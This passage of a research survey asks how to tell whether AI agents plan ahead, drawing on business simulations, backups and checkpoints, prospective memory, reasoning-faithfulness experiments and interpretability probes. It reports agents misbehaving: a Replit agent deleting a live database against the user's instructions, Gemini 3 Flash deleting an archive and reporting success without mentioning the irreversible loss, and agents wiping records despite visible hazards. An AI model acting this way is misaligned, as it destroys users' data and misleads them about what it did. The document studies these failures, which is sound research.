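*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a longer and less predictable simulation in which an agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising and server capacity, and funds research that may take weeks to improve the product. Each of 16 models had three runs. Only the best runs of Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million) finished above the starting balance. Newer versions of all three models are now available.

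In its best run, Claude Fable 5's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as it paid for advertising, development, server capacity and daily operations, and it earned this spending back many times over. This fits planning ahead, but a simple program with no language model ended with $15.8 million, more than any model. From the first day, the program spent a fixed amount on improving the product for one group of customers, and on day 20 it began paying for advertising to that group. Although the program predicts nothing, its log would show nearly three weeks of preparation before the first advertisement.

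The researchers had done the program's planning in advance. They fixed the day advertising would start and chose the best of 24 versions of the rule after running each one for the full 500 days, with the same random seed as the models' runs. They also gave the program the most effective advertising channel, which the models had to discover. The comparison is therefore unfair to the models, but it does show that the most profitable run in the study came from a program that could not look ahead.

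Final scores are weak evidence about preparation for other reasons too. They reflect pricing, negotiation and luck as well as investment, and they vary widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in both of its other runs. Scores also depend on the harness. Claude Fable 5 earned less in Claude Code than in the researchers' minimal harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less in Codex.

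A better sign of foresight is whether an agent can predict the results of its own decisions. Each simulated week, the agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt in every run. This shows that they could estimate the results of their decisions when asked, but they may not have used those estimates when deciding what to buy.

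A shorter version of the simulation could test that. The researchers also ran the company for only 50 days and told the agents so. Many investments can't pay for themselves in that time, so an agent that looks ahead should invest much less than at the start of the long version. Comparing early spending in the two versions would amount to a need-removal test. The researchers conclude that the models are weak even at short-term goals, because none they tested ended the 50 days above its starting cash, but final cash doesn't show whether the agents adjusted to the shorter run.

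### Counting preparation instead of profit

To measure preparation, an analyst would have to start from the later needs, such as a rush of customers that requires more server capacity, and check what the agent did before each one. Two rates describe the result:

coverage = needs the agent prepared for in time / needs that arose

use rate = preparations that a later step used / preparations the agent made

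Suppose ten rushes occur during a run. One agent buys extra capacity 12 times and has it ready for nine of the rushes, so its coverage is 90% (nine of ten rushes) and its use rate is 75% (nine of 12 purchases). Another buys capacity twice, both times just before a rush, so its coverage is 20% and its use rate is 100%. If the second agent charges higher prices, the two could finish with the same amount of cash. A third agent that buys capacity every week would have full coverage and a low use rate, a pattern that might come from habit.

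This counting is easy in formal planning tasks because the rules identify every precondition. A program could list each action whose preconditions were false five steps earlier and check whether the agent made them true in time. Business simulations need more work, since an analyst has to decide what counts as a need. But they can be reset, and the way they handle randomness makes reruns easier to compare. YC-Bench contains no randomness beyond its starting conditions. CEO-Bench uses separate random number generators for different parts of the market, so a change in the agent's behaviour in one part doesn't alter chance events in the others. An analyst could therefore delete one early investment, let the agent continue, and compare the two runs without different chance events obscuring the result.

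## Saving state before a risky change

An agent in a business game buys a machine early in order to use it, but an agent that copies a database before running a risky script needs the copy only if something goes wrong. Agents can also save their work by writing notes or committing it to git, the version-control system most programmers use. Sometimes the software around the model saves a checkpoint that the agent can return to.

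### What each kind of save keeps

| Kind of save | Keeps | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Note | Whatever the agent wrote down | The files themselves |
| Copy of one file or database | That file as it was | Changes anywhere else |
| Git commit | The project files that git tracks | Installed packages, running services, databases outside the project |
| Checkpoint of the disk | All files, including installed packages | Running programs and what they hold in memory |
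| Full sandbox snapshot | The whole machine, including running programs | Anything outside the machine, such as an email already sent |

In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a repair task in which part of the progress is stored in a database outside the project folder. Partway through, they saved a snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated machine in which the agent works, and had new agents finish the job. All the new agents used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Those that started from the beginning failed in all five attempts, as did those given only the code changes that git had recorded. Those given the full snapshot succeeded in four of five.

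The design made this result likely, because the final check required the database. The database was also an ordinary file, so a checkpoint of the disk might have worked as well, but the study didn't test one. Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots the study used.

On a task where all the progress was in the code, restoring the code changes was enough in all four attempts. On five ordinary command-line tasks, starting afresh up to three times solved 17 of 25 cases, while making one attempt and then continuing from its snapshots solved 6 with the same total budget. A snapshot preserves mistakes as well as progress, and a new agent has to work out what the previous one was doing. One continuation used about 190,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process), while a successful fresh attempt at the same task needed about 90,000.

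The one snapshot failure on the repair task had a similar cause. The snapshot saved the machine, including the database, but no record of what was left to do, so the new agent started the server and declared the job finished without making a remaining change to the database.

### What a checkpoint is worth

In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time a checkpoint saves after a crash. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and divided each run into three or four long stages. For each of 53 pairs, they made the run fail at a chosen point and had the agent recover once with a checkpoint from just before the failure and once without. The table gives averages for the ten tasks on which the agent reached a correct fix again.

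| Checkpoint | Work it protected | Time it saved after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| The first one | 156.5 seconds | 100.0 seconds |
| Another, one stage later | 41.8 seconds | −1.1 seconds |

These savings already account for the 4.4 seconds it took to make a checkpoint. The later checkpoint saved no measurable time because a recovering agent works out the solution again instead of repeating its old steps, and the time this takes has little to do with how long the lost work took. The runs were also unusual because about three quarters of the work was in the first stage, so a task with several long stages might benefit from more checkpoints.

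Every run in the experiment crashed. Before subtracting the time needed to make it, the first checkpoint saved about 104 seconds, so by the earlier calculation for backups, making it saves time on average if the chance of a crash is above roughly 4%. The later checkpoint didn't save time overall even when a crash was certain.

The agent also rated the importance of each stage. Among the first checkpoints, the ratings tended to be lower where the checkpoint saved more time (correlation −0.58, on only ten tasks). The number of tool calls in the stage predicted the time saved much better (0.85). There is no sign here that the agent could tell which work was most worth saving, but it was not asked how much losing each stage would matter.

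Agents can also lose good work through their own later edits. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 914 failed runs by seven models, the strongest being GPT-5, in which the agent edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. In 97 of these runs, the agent had earlier written something close to the official fix and then overwritten or spoiled it, typically six steps later. In five, the earlier version matched the official fix exactly, and all five versions passed the tests when the researchers submitted them.

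A commit after every edit would have preserved the five fixes, but the agent would still have had to know which version to return to, and the tests that confirmed the fixes are hidden from agents on this benchmark. Kim and colleagues say that running tests after each relevant edit could also multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. They estimate that checkpoints could rescue at most 30 of the 97 runs, but they didn't rerun any agent with checkpoints to check.

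### Who decided to save

A save in a log can come from the harness, the instructions or the model. Claude Code's automatic file copies came from the harness, and so did the snapshots in Graviet and Shah's system, which followed events such as file edits and test runs. When the harness or a user triggers the save, a person did the thinking ahead, so only a save that the model chose to make can be evidence that the model looked ahead. Even then, the model may have acted from habit, for example if it commits after every edit regardless of the risk.

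AgentAbstain includes a case showing that a requested save can be weak evidence of planning ahead. The user asked the agent to archive a copy of one file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash, an older model, made an archive folder and then deleted it along with the rest. It reported success and never mentioned that the deletion couldn't be undone.

That log shows that a model can save a file without protecting the copy, though its first half alone might suggest foresight. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Liu and colleagues picked the case to illustrate a distinct kind of failure and ran each model only once per task. The model may have taken "everything" literally rather than overlooked the archive, although a careful agent would have asked whether the user meant it.

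An agent that doesn't make a backup may still have planned ahead. The harness may already have saved the old version, or the agent may have had no reason to save anything because it was working in a disposable sandbox.

### Real losses and unnoticed dangers

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr. The user had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recreates this and other reported incidents in simulation. In its version, the project's tests recreate a table in a database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check a bug fix wipes 1,206 real records.

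Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wiped the records in about half of their runs. None of the 15 runs did so when the tests used a temporary database. In three runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code asked for permission and lost nothing.

An agent can only choose to make a backup against a particular danger if it notices the danger. The researchers had another model read 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from the rebuilt incidents. In 64 of those runs, the agent had already seen output that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard in its own text before acting.

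The researchers then added a note after every tool result, using incidents that each model had usually repeated. The table gives the share of runs that ended in harm.

| What the note said | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hazard | 83–98% | 83–98% |
| The hazard | 58% | 58–82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 2% | 2–62% |

The source gives only the range for the neutral note, so the first cell for Sonnet repeats it. An agent that worked out consequences for itself should need to be told only that the tests use the live database. Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in more than half of its runs when told this, but almost never did when it was also told that the data would be lost. The experiment measured harm rather than whether the agent made a backup, and an agent could also have avoided the loss by asking the user or choosing a different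 command.

In another rebuilt incident, saving a copy didn't prevent data loss. The files were placeholders, which Apple's iCloud storage can leave on a computer in place of files it keeps online. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. Codex and Claude Code both lost the files in three runs out of three, because the placeholders passed the check that the user relied on. The log would show a copy followed by a deletion, which would look like good practice. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided this loss.

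*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. Among reports with a known recovery outcome, 23% describe a total loss and another 17% a partial one, such as the loss of uncommitted git changes. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended outside the project, where a git commit usually wouldn't protect files. People are more likely to report serious losses than minor ones, so these percentages probably overstate how bad a typical mistake is.

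### Counting voluntary saves

A search found no study that counts how often agents save something, unprompted, before a destructive command. The material for such a count exists. Badertdinov and Golubev have released the program that sorted their logs into types of action, along with many of the logs. It has a category for git commands that inspect a project, but none for commits or backup copies, so an analyst would have to add one. The count could then proceed in four steps:

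1. List the commands that delete or overwrite something the agent can't easily recreate. Deleting a temporary file doesn't count, but rewriting the rows of a database does.
2. Check whether the agent saved that particular thing beforehand, in a place the command doesn't touch. A commit fails this check if the command deletes the whole project folder, because git normally keeps its history inside it.
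3. Remove the cases in which the user, the project's instructions or the harness called for a save or made one.
4. Divide the number of saves that remain by the number of destructive commands that remain.

To interpret how often an agent saves state before risky commands, we need to know how often it does so before safe ones. Suppose an agent copies the database before 30% of the commands that rewrite it. If it also copies the database before 28% of the commands that only read it, the copying is mostly routine. If it does so before only 2% of them, it responds to the difference between reading and rewriting, either because it works out the risk or because it has learned to react to certain commands. Varying the risk of the same command would help to separate these explanations.

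The available logs aren't ideal for this. Badertdinov and Golubev's logs record bug fixes in projects that already use git, where agents rarely need to destroy anything. The GitHub sessions in AgentLogs often lack the user's instructions, which the third step requires. Commits are also a poor measure of caution in those sessions, because an agent has to commit its changes to submit them for review.

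### Notes for later use

A note saves information rather than files, and it has an ordinary payoff lag if the agent uses it later. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates programs through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Screenshots quickly fill the model's prompt, so the harness keeps only the recent ones and summarises older history when space runs short. The agent can also call a note tool. In the report's example, it reads the total of overdue invoices in a spreadsheet, saves the figure in a note, and later puts it into a document.

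A note could be evidence of lookahead because the agent decides when to write it, whereas the harness controls when summaries are written. However, the note tool comes with suggested uses, such as recording facts, precautions and unfinished work. The invoice example is an illustration, and a researcher would need to test whether real notes depend on a later need. The researcher could give the agent the same spreadsheet in two versions of a task, only one of which asks for a document that includes the total. If the agent notes the total about as often in both versions, it is probably recording whatever looks important.

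An agent that writes something down must still act on it at the right moment. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory, or remembering to carry out an intention later, while doing other things. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they are approved. The agent should recall the request during a discussion about revising the slides, but share them only once, when the approval notice arrives.

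The PM-Bench benchmark tests this over a simulated week. The agent chooses everyday activities and has to carry out intentions from earlier in the week when the right time or event arrives. Some intentions change or are cancelled, and some depend on information the agent has to look up. The F1 score combines the share of due actions the agent took with the share of its actions that were due.

*Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat on a benchmark where it scored 67.7% with only the conversation as context. Adding any of six general memory systems, which store notes and retrieve those that seem relevant, lowered the score to between 46.5% and 58.3%. A note's resemblance to the current situation doesn't show whether it is time to act. A store that recorded the trigger, action and status of each intention raised the score to 82.9%. On the same benchmark,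 Bei and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 76% with a system that keeps intentions separate from decisions about when to act on them. The share of due actions the model missed fell from 57% to 25%.

In both systems, the harness prompts the model to look for new intentions and check pending ones as it works. The improvement therefore comes from a prompted routine, and the scores without a store better reflect what the models do unaided. PM-Bench also supplies the intentions, so an agent can do well without foreseeing any needs itself. Noting the invoice total before anyone asks for it would be better evidence of foresight, provided the agent doesn't also note every other total.

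## What written reasoning and internal states add

An agent that writes "I will need this later" just before saving an invoice total in a note may not be planning ahead. Its model learned from text in which people explain what they are doing, so it could produce the sentence simply because such explanations often come before a note. Researchers test whether a stated reason had any effect by changing it and seeing whether the action changes too.

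### Changing the reasoning

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes such a test on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, the simulated household. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong reason for the worse action, the model followed it 81.75% of the time. After further training in evaluating actions, the model did so 28.25% of the time. How much an action depends on the written reason therefore varies with training, so an analyst can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

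Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found that an agent depended strongly on written reasoning in a task closer to ordinary agent work. The agent had to move log files into an archive without touching any locked file. Messages announced when a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reasoned in writing before each command, 1.4 to 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. Without reasoning, 22.8% did. Neither filler text nor an accurate table of the locks provided the same benefit.

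The researchers then gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it, so the text clearly determined part of its choice. However, the agent was working out the present state of the files, which is easier to check than what it will need in ten steps.

A sentence that announces a decision can come too late to have caused it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, the small model that fetched a key to open a locked door in a text grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the text stated a choice outright, and in all but one of them the preference had settled first, typically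 523 tokens earlier.

The text still influenced the choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model always switched to that move if it had given the move it would otherwise have chosen a probability below 70%, and switched in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. An agent that writes "I will need this later" may have already decided on the action, but the sentence can still affect what it does next.

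### Lookahead in a board game

Models often write out possible futures at length before they act. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether models use these futures to choose their actions. Twenty-seven models played one another at four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 reasoning traces from the other 14. Many of these models, such as DeepSeek-R1, have newer successors.

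GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree of the moves the player considered, the opponent replies it considered to each move, and so on. For example, "If I go here, they go there, and then I win" is three moves deep. A person also converted 140 of the traces, and the two sets of trees had a similarity score of 0.956, where 1 means identical.

The models searched to an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. In earlier research on the same game, people searched an estimated four to six moves ahead, and experts searched further. The comparison is rough, because that research inferred people's search from the moves they played, while Chen and colleagues read the models' search from text. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. After accounting for this, Chen and colleagues found that depth made no measurable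 difference to winning.

To find out which parts of a tree mattered, the researchers fitted four mathematical models of the choice. All four score a position with the same kind of formula, h(s), which mainly counts lines of two, three or four pieces that the opponent hasn't blocked, but the models differ in which positions they score.

| Model of the choice | How it scores a candidate move |
|---|---|
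| No tree | Scores the position after every legal move and ignores the trace |
| Myopic | Scores the position right after each move considered in the trace |
| Full tree | Scores the ends of the branches and works back, assuming each player picks their best option |
| Discount | Mixes the myopic score with the value of the deeper positions |

In the discount model, the value of a position where the opponent moves next is

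V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min V(s′)

where s′ ranges over the positions after the opponent's replies. On the player's own turn, the minimum becomes a maximum. The weight γ runs from 0, which gives the myopic model, to 1, which gives the full tree.

For example, suppose a candidate move leads to a position that scores 5, and the trace considers two replies that lead to positions scoring 4 and −3. The myopic model values the move at 5. The full-tree model values it at −3, because the opponent would choose the reply that is worst for the player. With γ at 0.5, the move's value is 1. A player that acted on its own lookahead would reject this move if a safer one were available.

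The myopic model predicted the moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 players with enough usable data. When the two disagreed, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every player. A more general scoring formula gave a γ of zero for ten players and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may have made some use of deeper positions. In the earlier research on people, the tree-search model predicted moves better than the myopic one.

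Chen and colleagues also cut passages from three models' reasoning, fed the shortened text back and had each model choose again. They always removed the final decision so the model couldn't simply repeat it.

| What the researchers did besides removing the final decision | How often the move changed, for each of the three models |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Removed the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
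| Removed the whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but restored paragraphs about the chosen move alone | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Also restored paragraphs about the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly mattered, while the paragraphs about the opponent's replies added almost nothing. But the experiment has a gap, because a paragraph that mentions only the candidate move may contain a verdict, such as "this is too risky", that the model reached by looking further ahead. Restoring that paragraph would then also restore the benefit of the deeper search.

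Chen and colleagues suggest that a model could do better by giving distant positions little weight if its predictions become unreliable after a few moves.

A depth of 1.78 moves doesn't mean that agents can prepare only two steps ahead. The library agent that opens `RELEASING.md` at step 2 and uses it at step 12 doesn't have to simulate the steps between, only to realise that a release will probably involve rules and that the file probably contains them. Coding also differs from four-in-a-row. A coding agent has no opponent, so it rarely needs to consider the worst of several replies, but it often can't predict what a script will do, whereas the game's rules are fixed. The depth figure also comes from a single game, chosen partly because models were unlikely to have seen much of it in training. The more relevant finding for agent logs is that a model can write a correct account of a later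 step and then choose as if it hadn't. An analyst who finds a passage about step 12 in the reasoning at step 2 still has to show that the passage affected the choice.

### Plans that agents declare and don't follow

Agents also write plans for whole tasks. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B each chose a type of plan, wrote one, and then worked through the task in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in the prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

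Agents kept to the plan in 12 to 45% of runs, depending on the model, on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web. On WebArena, also a web benchmark, they did so in 42 to 68%. In ALFWorld, agents followed plans of four or five steps in 37 to 50% of runs and plans of six or seven steps in 5 to 21%, and they almost never followed longer ones. Longer plans give an agent more chances to deviate, but this explains only part of the drop. An agent with an 85% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan 44% of the time and a seven-step plan 32% of the time.

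These figures are approximate. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35. People evidently find it hard to say whether an agent followed its plan. Leaving a plan can also be good judgement. An agent that planned to search two drawers for a knife has no reason to open the second if it finds the knife in the first.

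The plan didn't help much either, raising DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld tasks from 44% to 48%. When the harness enforced the plan's structure, the rate rose to between 56% and 92%, though the highest figure came from a method that tries several plans and keeps the best result. Reasoning written just before an action can determine it, as in the log-file task, but a plan written many steps earlier seems to have much less influence. A plan stated at the top of a log is therefore weak evidence about why the agent prepared at step 8.

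### Agents with a simulator

An agent might fail to use its own predictions because they are unreliable. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving nine models a tool that copies the environment, performs an action in the copy and reports the result. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, controlling a robot arm and pushing boxes onto targets. The table gives results for five of the models, all of which now have successors.

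| Model | Used the simulator at least once | Success without it | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |

GPT-5 rarely asked for a simulation, while Llama 4 Maverick nearly always did and performed worse. GPT-5 never used the video generator that supplied simulations for questions about images. Requiring the agents to simulate each action before taking it lowered success further. Runs with more simulations also failed more often, although agents may have asked for more simulations on harder tasks.

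An agent that is reluctant to use the simulator may still be looking ahead. A capable model may be able to predict one move on a small grid without it, though GPT-5's success at crossing the lake rose from 77% to 89% when the simulator was available. But most of these agents gained nothing from accurate predictions. According to Qian and colleagues, many of them went in circles or kept replanning without making progress. Explicit search helped on the knowledge-graph questions, where a fixed procedure determined what to simulate and how to use the results, whereas these agents had to decide both themselves. The study didn't include any Claude or Gemini models.

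### Probes and the next ten moves

A model may also look ahead without writing anything down. The place to look for this is in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. The simplest kind computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned from examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. To look for foresight in the library agent, a researcher could collect activations from many moments early in its runs, label each one by whether the agent later wrote release notes, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new runs, the activations contain information about the later step.

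Arghal and colleagues trained a more complex probe on GPT-OSS-20B in the text grid. It took activations from the agent's first decision and predicted the next ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its guess for one move to help with the next. They trained it on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300 others. A five-move prediction counted as correct only if all five matched the agent's actual moves. The table gives the highest accuracy for each prediction length.

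| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Best probe | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% |

Random guessing is easy to beat because an agent crossing a grid often makes several moves in the same direction. The figure for one move comes from activations after the model's written reasoning, and the other figures come from activations before it. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time. If it had been equally accurate on each move and its errors had been independent, it would have predicted five moves in a row 1.2% of the time, so the 7.3% it achieved reflects some information about the route.

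After reasoning, the same calculation with 66.5% gives 13% for five moves, but the actual figure was below 7.3%. The activations just before the agent acted contained much more information about the next move than about later ones. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the wider route to the immediate choice. The agent also reasons again before every move, so it may not have decided its fifth move at the start. It could know where the goal was without having chosen a route, and the probes did recover the goal's rough location.

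Probes can also show that an apparent failure of planning had a different cause. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed the agent's internal map of the grid and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. An agent may likewise take the wrong preparatory action because it misunderstood a project, even if it planned correctly based on what it believed.

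A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. When Arghal and colleagues edited activations in a single layer, the agent's choices didn't change until they edited every layer at once. Okcu and colleagues found that pushing the activations toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases, far less often than adding one sentence to the text. These failures don't prove that the model didn't use the information, because the researchers may have edited the wrong places.

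### Planning a rhyme

The best evidence that a model uses a hidden plan comes from text generation. A model writes one token at a time, but some words make sense only because of a later one. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended the line with "a powerful habit".

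Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this idea into a general criterion. They look for features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to correspond to a recognisable word or idea. A model is planning for a later word if one of its features meets two conditions:

- The feature promotes the later word before the model reaches it.
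- Suppressing the feature at that early point changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output.

The model is improvising if the feature matters only just before the model writes the word. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. No feature met both conditions for planning, and those for "habit" had an effect only just before the model wrote the word. Two models can therefore produce equally good rhymes, one by planning and the other by improvising.

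The same small model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task it had to sort pairs of values by their second item, which in Python requires an extra instruction containing the number 1. When the model was about to write the comma that introduces this instruction, a feature already promoted the 1 that would come eight tokens later. When that feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The comma was a small preparatory action, and the experiment shows that the later need for the 1 helped cause it. In other tasks, and sometimes at other points in the same program, the model improvised.

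Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* why the test must include suppressing or replacing activations. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they examined, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of attempts at the most sensitive layer, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they still relied on the last word of the first line. The probe alone would have suggested that all three stored their plan at the line break.

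Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also require the planned word to shape the words before it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" first. They analysed the features of five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and only the largest reliably did this. Suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features but used them less reliably.

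Even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom planned several tokens ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the larger models toward a different rhyme in a couplet, the models produced it about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the models represented the sound they needed and did little to prepare for it.

Both results come from small models, but Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why agents might plan more. During ordinary pretraining, a model always sees the correct earlier words, so it never has to deal with the results of its own poor preparation. In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own choices, which may put more pressure on it to plan. Developers train coding agents with reinforcement learning, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test whether this increases planning.

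### Applying the criterion to an agent

Researchers could adapt the rhyme experiments to the library agent. They would find the features that represent writing the release notes, check that they are active when the agent opens `RELEASING.md` at step 2, and suppress them at that step. If the agent then skips the guide but still fixes the loan period competently, the later task helped to cause the early read. An agent that relies on a stored value for opening such files might not represent the later task at all, so this test could help distinguish the two explanations when behaviour alone cannot.

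Internal evidence of planning would be harder to interpret in an agent than in a rhyme. The user's request mentions the release, so features for the release are active whether or not the agent is planning. Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say" and exclude them, because a feature for a word already in the prompt may reflect only that the model is attending to it. Nearly everything an agent's task requires is at least hinted at in the prompt. The researcher would have to look for something the agent must infer, such as that the notes file has a required name.

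### What would count as strong evidence

The invented program `marl` is a good test case because the agent must run `marl tally` before its first edit for `marl seal` to work at the end. Strong evidence of planning ahead would need three results from the same model on the same task.

First, the agent should pass the need-removal test, running `marl tally` at the right time and only in versions of the task that need it.

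Before the agent runs `marl tally`, its written reasoning should also mention what `marl seal` will need, and the choice should depend on that passage. To test this, the researcher could delete the passage or change it to state that `marl seal` finds the count by itself. Deleting an unrelated passage of the same length should have no effect. Changing the facts is better than inserting a recommendation, since a model may follow any recommendation it reads. If deleting the passage doesn't change the choice, the result would be hard to interpret, because the agent could have worked out the need again.

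Finally, suppressing the internal features that represent the later need should stop the agent from preparing without disrupting the rest of its work. Suppressing unrelated features should not stop the preparation. If the written reasoning contains no trace of the later step, only this kind of evidence could show that the model took it into account.

Research on GPT-OSS-20B comes closest to this combination. Researchers have compared its key-fetching with and without a door, changed its reasoning, and edited its activations, all in simple grids. The activation edits mostly failed, and the experiments didn't target the same preparatory action.

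Outsiders can obtain only the first result for the leading commercial models, because they have neither the full reasoning nor the weights. These models include the three newest in the reservation test, which were the most careful.

Open-weight models allow all three kinds of test, but the tools for analysing their internal states lag behind the models. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't analyse the features of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model because no one had built the necessary tools, and the smaller models they could analyse struggled with complex planning tasks. The developers of commercial models can run all three kinds of test on their own agents, because they have the written reasoning, the weights and the computing power.
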